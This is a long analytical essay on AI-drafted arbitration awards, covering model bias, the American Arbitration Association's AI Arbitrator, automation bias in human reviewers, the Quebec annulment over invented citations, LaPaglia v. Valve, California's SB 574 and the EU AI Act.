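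Part of the cause may be that models learned the same human biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made closely correlated errors when forecasting events, and that their biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. Five topics are very few, and the reported correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates the shared bias, because any two forecasters who keep answering "about 50 percent" will miss in the same direction each time. But if the finding holds, it is a problem for the idea that a model merely reflects us. People disagree, which lets a group correct some of its members' mistakes, and models that have all learned the same average human view have much less of that protection.

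The Lemon results give a rough idea of how a panel would have ruled. If ChatGPT 5.5 and the two Claude versions had voted on each of the 99 cases, the four customers who won under both Claude versions would have won. ChatGPT's three votes for customers could have added at most three more. So the panel would have found for between four and seven customers, compared with 14 under Opus 4.7 and probably at least nine under the jurors. With two versions of Claude, this panel is less diverse than the one Ast, George and Dean have in mind. But the example shows that a majority vote overrides a model that disagrees with the others, which improves the result only if that model was wrong.

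Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without always making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. On the first test, this larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models. On the second, it was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent. They recommend measuring the models' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing how to count votes. In arbitration, those answers would be experts' independent decisions, which Lemon's 99 cases still lack.

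Panels would be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. In the Lemon experiment, a person reviewing only the cases where the two Claude versions disagreed would have read 11 files instead of 99. Kohli's unanimous errors suggest that the person should also check some cases where the models agreed.

A panel may not be necessary to stop companies from shopping for a favourable model. An independent body could keep a list of tested models and draw one at random for each case after it was filed. The company that wrote the contract would then have no say in which model was used, although any bias the listed models shared would remain.

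## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Ast, George and Dean tested their models on complaints that people had already decided, but in November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began using a language model on live disputes. Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as the first time a major arbitral institution has deployed an AI tool to generate awards. The association calls the system the AI Arbitrator, although a person reviews and signs every award. The association first used it for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and has since opened it to commercial disputes of the same kind.

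### From filing to signature

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to use the system. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and a case that already had to go to the association moves to its ordinary procedure.

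Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. The system summarises these submissions, and the parties can correct mistakes. The system then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties can comment on this summary. A homeowner might point out that the timeline omits a phone call about the leak. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties at this stage as "the first level of human oversight".

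After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback, and then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part, and must normally finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Once the award is out, the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

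The association's website calls the system mainly an analytical and summarising tool that does not decide cases on its own, but under the rules, the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision in the case". The rules probably better reflect how a reviewer experiences the process, since the reviewer starts from that decision.

The system also picks the human arbitrator. This should remove the advantage that brokerage firms gain in securities arbitration by knowing whom to strike from a list. But the panel is small, with fewer than ten arbitrators available in late 2025 and 17 now named on the website. A party can object to an arbitrator for bias, lack of diligence or a legal disqualification. Under the rules as written, the association replaces the arbitrator whenever a party objects on one of these grounds, without first deciding whether the objection is justified.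 A builder with dozens of cases could learn which arbitrators tend to cut its claims and object to those arbitrators.

### What the system learned from

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), developers trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The system uses OpenAI's models, according to an extract from The Verge in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

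Other accounts of the data differ. McKinsey says the draft awards are grounded in "decades of case data and experience". But in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), a collection of comments by twelve practitioners, Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler report that the data were about 1,400 documents-only case files from a recent two-year period. Whole case files would be much better training data than awards alone, because they show the evidence the arbitrator had.

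Bates and Torres-Fowler also call the awards in documents-only cases "skeletal" compared with fully reasoned ones. This is hard to reconcile with the association's statement that the system learned from "actual arbitrator reasoning". If many of the awards contained little reasoning, the experts who labelled the examples must have supplied much of it, and their views would matter more than the figure of 1,500 awards suggests.

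The meaning of "trained" is also unclear here. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions carefully engineered prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents and gives them to the model before it writes. The association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* describes a multi-agent system, in which several AI components handle different parts of the job. The association may have used the awards to adjust OpenAI's models, or mostly to write instructions and choose examples.

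In *AI in ADR* (2026), Puri, a former California judge, reports that, according to the association, the system doesn't consult the internet or other public sources while it works. That should help keep invented cases out of an award, but it doesn't remove anything OpenAI's models learned before the association received them. A bias towards builders could have come from OpenAI's data, its post-training, the old awards, the experts' labels or the prompts.

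It is also unclear which side the awards favour. Daniel Guadalupe, another of the twelve practitioners, wondered whether they might favour owners over contractors in home improvement disputes, because so many laws protect consumers from deceptive building firms. That would be the opposite of the bias in the kitchen example. Best Lawyers asks which cases the 1,500 awards decided and who won, which the association could disclose without naming the parties.

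The association says it has "detected and corrected biases", according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). It deserves some credit for looking. It also used feedback from arbitrators in a pilot, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), and Bates and Torres-Fowler praise it for being open about the model, the data and the testing. But in its launch statements, FAQ and rules, the association doesn't identify the biases it found, explain how it measured them, report how much of each remained or give an error rate. Nobody appears to have published a counterfactual test of the system.

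### Speed and cost

The association's website lists savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. These are the seller's own figures, and they predate any award. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published three weeks before the launch, attributed savings of "20–25%" in time and "35% or greater" in cost to early testing. The website now attributes the same numbers to "early results". Neither source gives a baseline, so it's unclear whether "cost" covers only the association's fees or also the parties' legal fees.

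Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, four months after launch, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. A respondent who owes money may not want a faster decision. The association does not seem to have since published the number of awards or how often reviewers changed the draft. Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know, for each case, whether the reviewer confirmed or overturned the machine's decision.

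The association's figures for time savings are also not quite consistent. It told Akin that a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days should take about 30 to 45. If the ends of those ranges correspond, that is a reduction of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the advertised figure.

The rules suggest that much of the saving depends on the parties. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the respondent's answer, the claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply take

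$$10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 \text{ business days}$$

and the award can take another five. That comes to nine weeks, or 63 days, without counting the time for feedback or a reply on a counterclaim. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early. The machine's speed matters mainly in the last stage, and a human arbitrator who could write a short award in five days would be just as fast under the same deadlines.

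The fixed price of $2,500 is a more solid benefit. It is about 6 percent of the $40,000 at stake in the kitchen dispute, and both sides know it in advance. Omer Er, one of the practitioners, thinks lower costs could significantly help smaller contractors and subcontractors. Without a less expensive option, a small firm might write off an unpaid invoice and never get a decision.

### McCormack's comparison with human deciders

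Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, led the association while it built the system and became its main public defender. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reported that she would step down on October 2, 2026. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that the AI company Clio had hired her as general manager of judiciary. She knows the failings of courts from running them, but she also had a product to promote at the association and probably has one at Clio.

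She argues that AI can be more open than human deciders and easier to audit. She also points to human deciders' long delays and to prices that many people can't afford. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, the interviewer notes that she says several times that people are unreliable. Her point about price is fair, and so is her point about delay when the alternative is a crowded court rather than a prompt arbitrator. Her claims about openness and reliability are currently harder to accept.

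Parties can inspect how the system summarised their case, which is an improvement on ordinary arbitration, where a homeowner may learn only from the award that the arbitrator misunderstood the invoice for the roof. But they can't see the analysis of the issues, the draft or the reviewer's changes, which would show how the system chose between their arguments. A human arbitrator's drafts are private too, so the parties are no worse off in this respect, but McCormack argued that AI would be better.

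There may be good reasons to keep the draft private, since a reviewer might hesitate to change it if the party it favoured could see what it had lost. Still, three lawyers from Winston & Strawn, writing in the collection by Er and colleagues, think that once the system handles complex cases, it may be warranted to disclose the draft, or at least the AI's role and the arbitrator's reliance on it.

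A losing party will also find it hard to get the draft afterwards. The rules let a party request copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses in any later lawsuit, and neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case. Arbitration providers often have such protections. But these rules leave nearly all auditing of the system to its owner, which is a problem if the system's main advantage is that people can audit it.

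The association says it monitors the system by comparing its outcomes with those of experienced human arbitrators. This is a sensible check for gross errors, but it has the same weakness as testing a model on past awards. It also cannot show that the system is more reliable than human arbitrators, because it scores the system on agreement with them. McCormack's view of human decision-makers is a reason to test against fresh expert decisions instead.

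The American Arbitration Association also compares its system to AI in insurance and finance, where scrutiny for bias has improved the tools over time. Outside regulators do much of that scrutiny, and American arbitration has no equivalent. The European Union comes closer with its AI Act. Akin notes that the Act treats systems that help to apply the law in alternative dispute resolution as "high-risk" and imposes duties on the quality of training and testing data, accuracy and human oversight. Those duties would fall mostly on the provider, and parties would have to check whether the Act covers their case.

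Outsiders could do some testing themselves with another of the association's products, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to make a nonbinding prediction of the result from one party's documents. In principle, a homeowners' group could submit the same file many times, changing only the builder's history. The results could suggest which biases to look for in the AI Arbitrator. They wouldn't settle how it behaves, because it receives submissions from both sides, and Popov's filenames show that small differences in how a model receives a document can change its bias.

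The simulator would probably be more useful to repeat players, who could reuse what they learned in later cases. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith foresee parties building "shadow" models of the AI Arbitrator and rehearsing their arguments on them, which would give an advantage to whoever has the best tools. A homeowner with one dispute has much less reason to pay for that.

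### The person who signs

The American Arbitration Association relies on the human arbitrator to address most concerns about bias. *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) calls that role "central", and the FAQ makes the reviewer responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency. Whether this works depends on how people respond to a finished answer from a machine.

A proposed figure can influence a judge even when it contains no useful information. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first ruled on a request to dismiss the case for falling below the $75,000 minimum for federal court, although the damages obviously exceeded it. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among the others. The AI Arbitrator's draft also contains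 a figure, which looks far better supported than the claim that this plaintiff's case was worth less than $75,000.

Experts also follow bad advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 and 46 percent correctly. Experience helped a great deal, which is encouraging for a panel of senior construction lawyers, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

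The association trains its reviewers to check the system's analyses, but this training may help less than hoped. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, while the others scored 85 percent.

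People don't always defer, however. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomly varied whether a Wisconsin court saw a risk score in bail cases, and found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. A judge can easily ignore a risk score, because the judge still has to make the decision and explain it. A draft award already contains a decision and an explanation, so an arbitrator who rejects it has to write another one.

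None of these experiments involved arbitrators reviewing an AI's draft, and the association's procedure may reduce the danger. The arbitrator edits the list of issues and comments on the analysis before the system writes a draft, so a careful reviewer can catch a mistake early. But the system still goes first at every stage. The procedure would be stronger if the arbitrator read the file and wrote down a provisional figure before seeing any of the system's analysis.

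That would take time, which somebody has to pay for. If $1,500 of the $2,500 fee went to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour, it would cover less than four hours. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of McDermott Will & Emery point out that an arbitrator who relies on the draft without independently reviewing the evidence is more likely to let errors through, while one who analyses all the evidence may cancel the savings. They add that nobody yet knows how much arbitrators will defer to the system, and that this may vary between them. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, has the same worry about the longer term, as arbitrators shift from deciding cases to validating decisions after the fact.

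Imperfect review could still be good enough if the drafts are accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of them, leaving 50 wrong awards. If arbitrators working alone would get 80 of the same 1,000 cases wrong, reviewed drafts produce fewer errors. But they could also produce more bias. The errors of many different arbitrators would tend to fall on both sides, whereas if the system leans towards builders, most of the 50 remaining errors could go against homeowners, because reviewers can rarely spot a consistent lean in a single file.

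Even if the association published how often reviewers change a draft, the number would be hard to interpret. A rate of 2 percent might mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them closely. The association could find out by planting mistakes in drafts for practice files and counting how many its reviewers catch. Some of these mistakes could favor the builder by $9,000 without making any single sentence obviously wrong.

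Trust makes this test more important. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) announced a survey, run with Jus Mundi, of arbitration professionals. Jus Mundi is a legal research company that sells AI tools. Respondents who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who don't. This comparison can't show whether experience increases trust, as the title claims, or whether people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Both sponsors would benefit from the first explanation. If experience does increase trust, that is good only where the tools deserve it. A reviewer who has signed fifty sound drafts may well read the next one less carefully.

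### From businesses to employees and consumers

Construction disputes were a favourable place for the association to start. Both parties are often businesses, which can pay for advice and might arbitrate again. The sums are modest, the documents are fairly standard, and the cases don't depend on witness credibility. Either side can refuse the system after the dispute arises and still get a human arbitrator. Premise 4 of the training-data argument, that people may choose by contract how to settle their disputes, is about as strong as it ever gets when two contractors are arguing over an invoice on these terms. They would choose better if they knew the bias test results, but they are free to take the risk.

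That freedom depends on when people give their consent. Quinn Emanuel writes that parties can agree to the system before or after a dispute arises, which would allow a builder to put it in a standard contract. The current rules still seem to give the respondent a choice once a claim comes in. But a homeowner making a claim against the builder would be the claimant, and might feel bound by the clause. The association alone interprets the rules, and each case is governed by the version in force when it is filed, so a person who signs a contract in 2026 may end up under rules from 2029.

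Bloomberg Government reports that workers' lawyers already see employment arbitration as favouring employers. Consent is also weakest in employment and consumer cases, where people often give it by accepting a standard contract. The simplest protection would be to keep the present opt-in for each dispute and make any earlier agreement to use the system unenforceable against a consumer or employee.

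The lack of witnesses would also matter much more in employment cases. The system and the arbitrator consider only what the parties submit, and the rules provide no way to make one side hand over documents. In a dispute about a roof, both sides usually have the contract, invoices and photographs. In a dispute about a dismissal, the employer has the personnel files and managers' emails, while the employee's best evidence may be their own account of a conversation. Even a perfectly neutral model would tend to favour the employer on this evidence. Testers who changed only the parties' names or histories would not detect this, because the advantage comes from who holds the evidence.

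Yet McCormack's point about cost is most persuasive in these cases. Someone owed $3,000 in wages may never find a lawyer, and the right to a careful human arbitrator is of little use to someone who can't afford one. Gorer warns of a two-tier system in which people with large claims get extended human deliberation and people with small ones get a machine. But the machine would give many people with small claims a hearing they otherwise wouldn't get, provided that the fee came down. At $2,500, the AI Arbitrator would cost this worker most of the value of the claim.

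## Quebec's annulled award and California's limits on AI arbitrators

In April 2026, a judge annulled the award in a dispute over care funding in Montreal after concluding that the arbitrator had handed the decision to an AI tool. The parties had not agreed to this, unlike people who use the AI Arbitrator, who agree beforehand that a model will draft their award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. The judge listed bias among the risks of AI, but bias played no part in the annulment.

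### Five invented authorities

Centre de Santé Osman, which cares for adults under contract with a public health authority, was the claimant in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It sought about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds ready but no residents or payment.

The agreement gave Osman 90 days to object in writing to a refusal. According to the authority, its final refusal came on November 3, 2021. Osman's association, ARIHQ, objected on August 1, 2024, which by that count was two and a half years late. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument on this point and dismissed the claim in August 2025.

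Jeanniot cited five authorities for his own legal reasoning: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award did not exist. He cited other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

### An award that may have been right

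Osman and ARIHQ gave two reasons for annulling the award. One was that the 90-day limit broke a Quebec rule against changing the three-year limitation period by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court reviewing an award can't correct the arbitrator's reading of the law, even of a mandatory rule, unless the result itself clashes with fundamental principles. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also already enforced a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim.

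A real precedent supported much the same result as the invented ones, and the award may well have been correct. The judge annulled it anyway because Jeanniot, by delegating his authority, had not followed the procedure the parties agreed to.

The health authority pointed out that Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. The judge agreed, but held that parties choose an arbitrator for their expertise and integrity and are entitled to have that person decide. Writing reasons also tests a decision, since judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to explain it. And arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their opinion.

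The authority also relied on immigration cases in which Canada's Federal Court had let decisions stand even though officials had used a software tool called Chinook. The judge replied that the court had let those decisions stand because the evidence showed that an officer had made them.

The ruling allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and translators as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. An award with minimal AI use, or with wrong references on a lesser issue, might not be annulled. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the invented authorities were central, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider. The judge told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

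The judge inferred from the invented citations, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. This is the weakest step in the judge's reasoning, because Jeanniot might have made up his own mind and then used a chatbot to find support, which would be careless but would leave the decision his. The inference seems fair when every supporting authority is false, but the evidence directly shows only that he didn't check them.

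The judgment could still influence courts elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec ground closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, and one in the Model Law, on which many countries have based their arbitration statutes.

### Bias in an award with sound citations

The health authority had argued that the judge needed expert evidence to find that the cited cases did not exist. The judge disagreed because the reference numbers plainly led to other decisions. *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving material that AI had invented, most often fake citations. Few faults in an AI draft are as easy to prove as a fake citation, and bias can't be checked by looking up a reference.

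Suppose the arbitrator in the kitchen dispute privately asked a chatbot to write the award and then checked every citation. The award orders the homeowner to pay $31,000, and $9,000 of that comes from the model's bias towards repeat players. The cited cases are real and the reasons are sensible, so to show the bias, the homeowner would have to prove that a model made the decision and that the model favors repeat players.

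The statistics would be the easy part. If the model's drafts varied with a standard deviation of $6,000, the homeowner could run the file 20 times with the builder's history and 20 times without it. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages would vary by chance, would be

$$6{,}000 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 1{,}900$$

dollars. A gap of $9,000 is nearly five times that, so it would be very hard to put down to luck.

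But the homeowner would need to know which model the arbitrator used and what instructions and documents it was given, and the arbitrator probably has the only record. The secrecy of deliberations, which the Quebec judge used as an argument against delegation, could also prevent the homeowner from getting that record. Even a clear test result would show only how the model behaves, not whether the arbitrator had corrected for it.

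The homeowner would then need a legal ground. Under the Quebec judgment, the simplest would be delegation, for which the bias would hardly matter. If the arbitrator had reviewed the draft conscientiously, delegation would be hard to argue. The homeowner would then have to persuade a court that undetected bias in the draft was a serious breach of procedure or public policy, a question the judgment doesn't resolve.

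The judge named programmers' prejudices and training data as sources of bias, and did not treat either as an excuse. The judge also said that companies make the risk worse by keeping their algorithms secret.

Arbitrators now have good reason to check citations, and tools that search legal databases should produce fewer false ones. These changes will remove the kind of evidence that exposed the Montreal award, but they won't make an undisclosed AI draft any less biased.

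### LaPaglia v. Valve

Evidence that an arbitrator relied on AI can be thin when the award contains no invented precedents, as in an earlier American case. John LaPaglia, who buys video games on the online store Steam, took its owner, Valve, to arbitration over allegedly inflated prices. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, combined the claim with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

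*Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025), filed for LaPaglia, asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because Saydah had allegedly outsourced the decision to AI. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. During a break, Saydah mentioned that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, a period that included Christmas and New Year, on the day he was due to leave for the Galápagos. According to the petition, the award also stated facts that nobody had put in the record, such as that horror elements were paying off for the gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph containing that statement, and ChatGPT answered that an AI probably had.

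Most of this evidence is weak. Fast work and an article about an aviation club don't show who decided the case, and a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is close to worthless. Morrow calls the Roblox statement untrue because Roblox is a children's game, but users have made many horror games for it. A better objection is that the statement came from outside the record, although human arbitrators can also add things they think they know.

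The petition relied on two of the narrow grounds in section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act. It argued that Saydah had refused to hear material evidence by excluding an expert report on Valve's market share. It also argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers by combining the claims and by relying on AI when the contract called for "a neutral arbitrator" and a written decision with reasons. Exceeding powers is probably the closest American equivalent of the Quebec ground, since an arbitrator who delegates the decision is not doing the job the parties assigned.

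In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on December 9, 2025, without reaching that argument. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. A petition to set an award aside must raise an issue of federal law on its face, or involve parties from different states and more than $75,000. LaPaglia's antitrust claims in the arbitration did not count as a federal issue in the petition. The petition also did not show that more than $75,000 was at stake, since the award gave him nothing, he had sought at most about $9,800 in damages, and the petition put no figure on his legal fees.

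According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. Legal observers told Bloomberg Government that this was the first court case about whether AI-assisted drafting means an arbitrator has outsourced their role. The dismissal left that question open.

The $40,000 kitchen dispute would also fall short of the $75,000 threshold, so the homeowner would usually have to challenge the award in a state court, as would most people with small claims.

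### What California enacted

California passed its own rules in 2026. Both houses approved the final version of SB 574, a bill by Senator Thomas Umberg, on August 31 with no votes against it. The governor signed it on September 30, according to both CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text. Under California's usual schedule, the law would take effect on January 1, 2027.

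Most of the law concerns lawyers. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping lawyers responsible for core legal work. For arbitrators, the law adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure, which contains two new rules:

- An arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to any generative AI tool.
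- Before relying on AI-generated information from "outside the record", an arbitrator must make "appropriate disclosures to the parties" and, as far as practical, let them comment on its use.

The section also preserves arbitrators' existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence. The disclosure rule would have helped LaPaglia if an AI tool did supply the remark about Roblox.

The June version would also have barred arbitrators from using AI to replace their independent analysis, barred them from giving it any task that could influence a decision, and made them responsible for every aspect of the award. Legislators dropped all three rules, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still includes the one on responsibility. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had remarked that the list used "various synonyms" for delegating, so legislators may have thought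 the extra rules redundant. But a ban on any task that could influence a decision might have covered even a summary of the evidence, so dropping it probably gives arbitrators more freedom.

Legislators also removed most of the bill's provisions on bias. Earlier versions would have required lawyers to remove biased content from AI material and to avoid discriminatory uses of AI. Under California's existing standard, judges should take reasonable steps to remove biased content from AI material they use. The new section has no equivalent for arbitrators beyond the general duty of neutrality.

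The section also sets no penalty and has no provision for what happens to an award that breaks the rules. A losing party would presumably have to use California's existing grounds for setting an award aside, such as the arbitrator exceeding their powers.

The bill's registered supporters in July were Oakland Privacy, the union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action. The Oakland Privacy letter that the committee quotes is mainly about keeping personal information out of public AI systems. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It said it had already given its arbitrators guidance and published AI standards, some of which matched the bill's aims. It warned that well-meant safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation".

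The association was also protecting its own product, the AI Arbitrator, which Puri wrote would be "virtually unusable" under the earlier wording. The opposition is partly justified, because a rule aimed at an arbitrator who secretly uses a chatbot could also block a system that both parties have chosen. But when a provider writes its own standards, a losing party has little to enforce.

### Whether a reviewed AI draft is still lawful

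In Quebec, an AI draft that an arbitrator reviews is probably lawful if the parties agreed to it. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* argues that parties may entrust part or all of the decision to an AI system, because the judgment protects their choice of procedure. They would then have very little room to challenge the result. The judgment that helped Osman could therefore leave a homeowner who had signed the builder's standard form worse off.

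Without such an agreement, a complete AI draft is risky in Quebec even if the arbitrator reads it carefully. The judge accepted that arbitrators may use AI as a drafting tool, but also wrote that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision. An arbitrator who only reads finished reasons may miss mistakes that writing them would have revealed. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, is stricter. Its guideline, as quoted by Arbitration Matters, advises arbitrators not to give AI tasks such as legal analysis if this could influence their decisions.

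California's rule is harder to apply to the AI Arbitrator because the rule has no exception for parties who consent. In its own rules, the association describes the system as making a "preliminary decision", which sounds like part of a decision-making process. A defender of the system could answer that the human arbitrator can rewrite the whole draft and makes the only decision that counts, or that the arbitrator delegates nothing because the parties gave the system its role.

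Both arguments are reasonable, and no court seems to have ruled on them yet. Arbitrators in California can probably use AI to summarise the record or to write up a decision they have already reached. If a model proposes an outcome before the arbitrator has decided, the losing party could plausibly argue that the arbitrator delegated part of the decision, even if the arbitrator reviewed the proposal carefully.

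It is also unclear whether the wording, which applies to "an arbitrator" who delegates, covers a system with no human arbitrator. A court would probably hesitate to read it as restricting partial automation but permitting full automation.

The Federal Arbitration Act does not address who drafts an award. Under that Act alone, an award that a human arbitrator has reviewed and adopted would probably survive a challenge. The argument that the arbitrator exceeded their powers becomes stronger the more a challenger can show that the arbitrator merely signed the award.

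### Whether federal law overrides the statute

The Federal Arbitration Act could still override California's rule, because it prevails over state laws that interfere with enforcing arbitration agreements or treat them worse than other contracts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) concluded in January that the bill should be safe because it guides how AI is used in arbitration and does not affect whether people can arbitrate their claims. The Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) presented the bill as a test of how far the state can go.

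The committee's argument works well in the ordinary case. If a contract promises a human arbitrator and that arbitrator secretly uses a chatbot to decide, the statute helps the parties get what they agreed to. The argument is much weaker when two companies have both chosen the AI Arbitrator, because the statute might then override their agreement. The US Supreme Court has said that the federal Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements "in accordance with their terms". The committee mentioned the AI Arbitrator as background but did not discuss this conflict.

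That phrase comes from *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), which Morrow's petition cites. But there the Supreme Court allowed California to apply one of its own arbitration rules, because the parties had chosen California law in their contract. The answer for SB 574 could therefore depend on the contract. A company that wants to use an AI arbitrator would have a better case if its contract named the AI system and applied the federal Act, not California's arbitration law, to the procedure, though a homeowner would be unlikely to notice either clause.

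Opponents of SB 82, another California law, have made a similar argument. SB 82 limits arbitration clauses to disputes arising from the contract that contains them. Reed Smith's *California SB 82 and the end of infinite arbitration* explains that opponents think the law disfavours arbitration, that supporters say it merely applies ordinary contract principles, and that it remains in effect until courts decide. SB 574 will probably be in the same position.

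### The European Union's conditions

The European Union's AI Act instead allows AI in dispute resolution but, as Akin notes, classes it as high-risk and attaches conditions. Once those conditions apply, providers will have to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They will also have to keep technical records and design the system so that the people overseeing it are aware of automation bias.

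This makes the training-data argument hard to use as a defence. If bias comes from human-made data, the Act requires the provider to look for it there.

The Act's preamble also says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision, so the EU and California are closer than the contrast between a ban and conditions suggests. The main difference is that the EU also regulates how providers build the AI system that produces the draft.

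The Act's data checks focus on biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A bias by sex or ethnic origin clearly qualifies. A bias towards builders who arbitrate often is less certain to qualify, because being new to arbitration is not a protected characteristic. A homeowner could still argue that such a bias affects the right to a fair hearing. The Act sets no figure for how much bias is too much, and a provider could check its data thoroughly and still miss a bias that came from post-training or from the product's instructions.

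### Banning delegation or testing for bias

A ban on delegation applies however fair the tool is. Suppose tests showed that a model favoured builders by $500 on average and human arbitrators favoured them by $3,000. An arbitrator in California still could not hand the model any part of the decision, and homeowners would lose an average of $2,500 per case as a result. Neither the Quebec judge nor the California committees weighed this serious cost.

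The training-data argument also doesn't undermine the ban. Even if a model's bias were innocent, or people shared it, the model would still not be the person the parties chose. The case for having that person decide must therefore be judged separately, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

The argument from the parties' choice is strong where they expected a human, as in Montreal, but it favors AI where both freely chose a machine. The argument about writing reasons is stronger than it first appears. Though the Quebec judge supported it with judges' experience rather than experiments, it is consistent with evidence that doctors often accept wrong advice from a machine. It still may not require a ban if arbitrators write provisional reasons before they see the machine's draft.

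The judge's other concerns are less persuasive. One was that programs cannot exercise discretion because they follow fixed logic to a predetermined result. This describes older software better than language models, though Katz and Zamir found that models applied rules more rigidly than people did. Another was that people might lose confidence in a justice system if they believed an opaque machine had made a decision. That is possible, but people might also come to trust a system with good published test results more than an arbitrator they know nothing about.

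A ban on delegation has a large practical advantage for a losing party, who does not have to measure bias. Osman, for example, did not have to show that the AI tool favoured health authorities. But the party still has to prove delegation, which is difficult when the citations are sound. An arbitrator who reviews an AI draft in good faith can also pass on its bias without breaking the rule.

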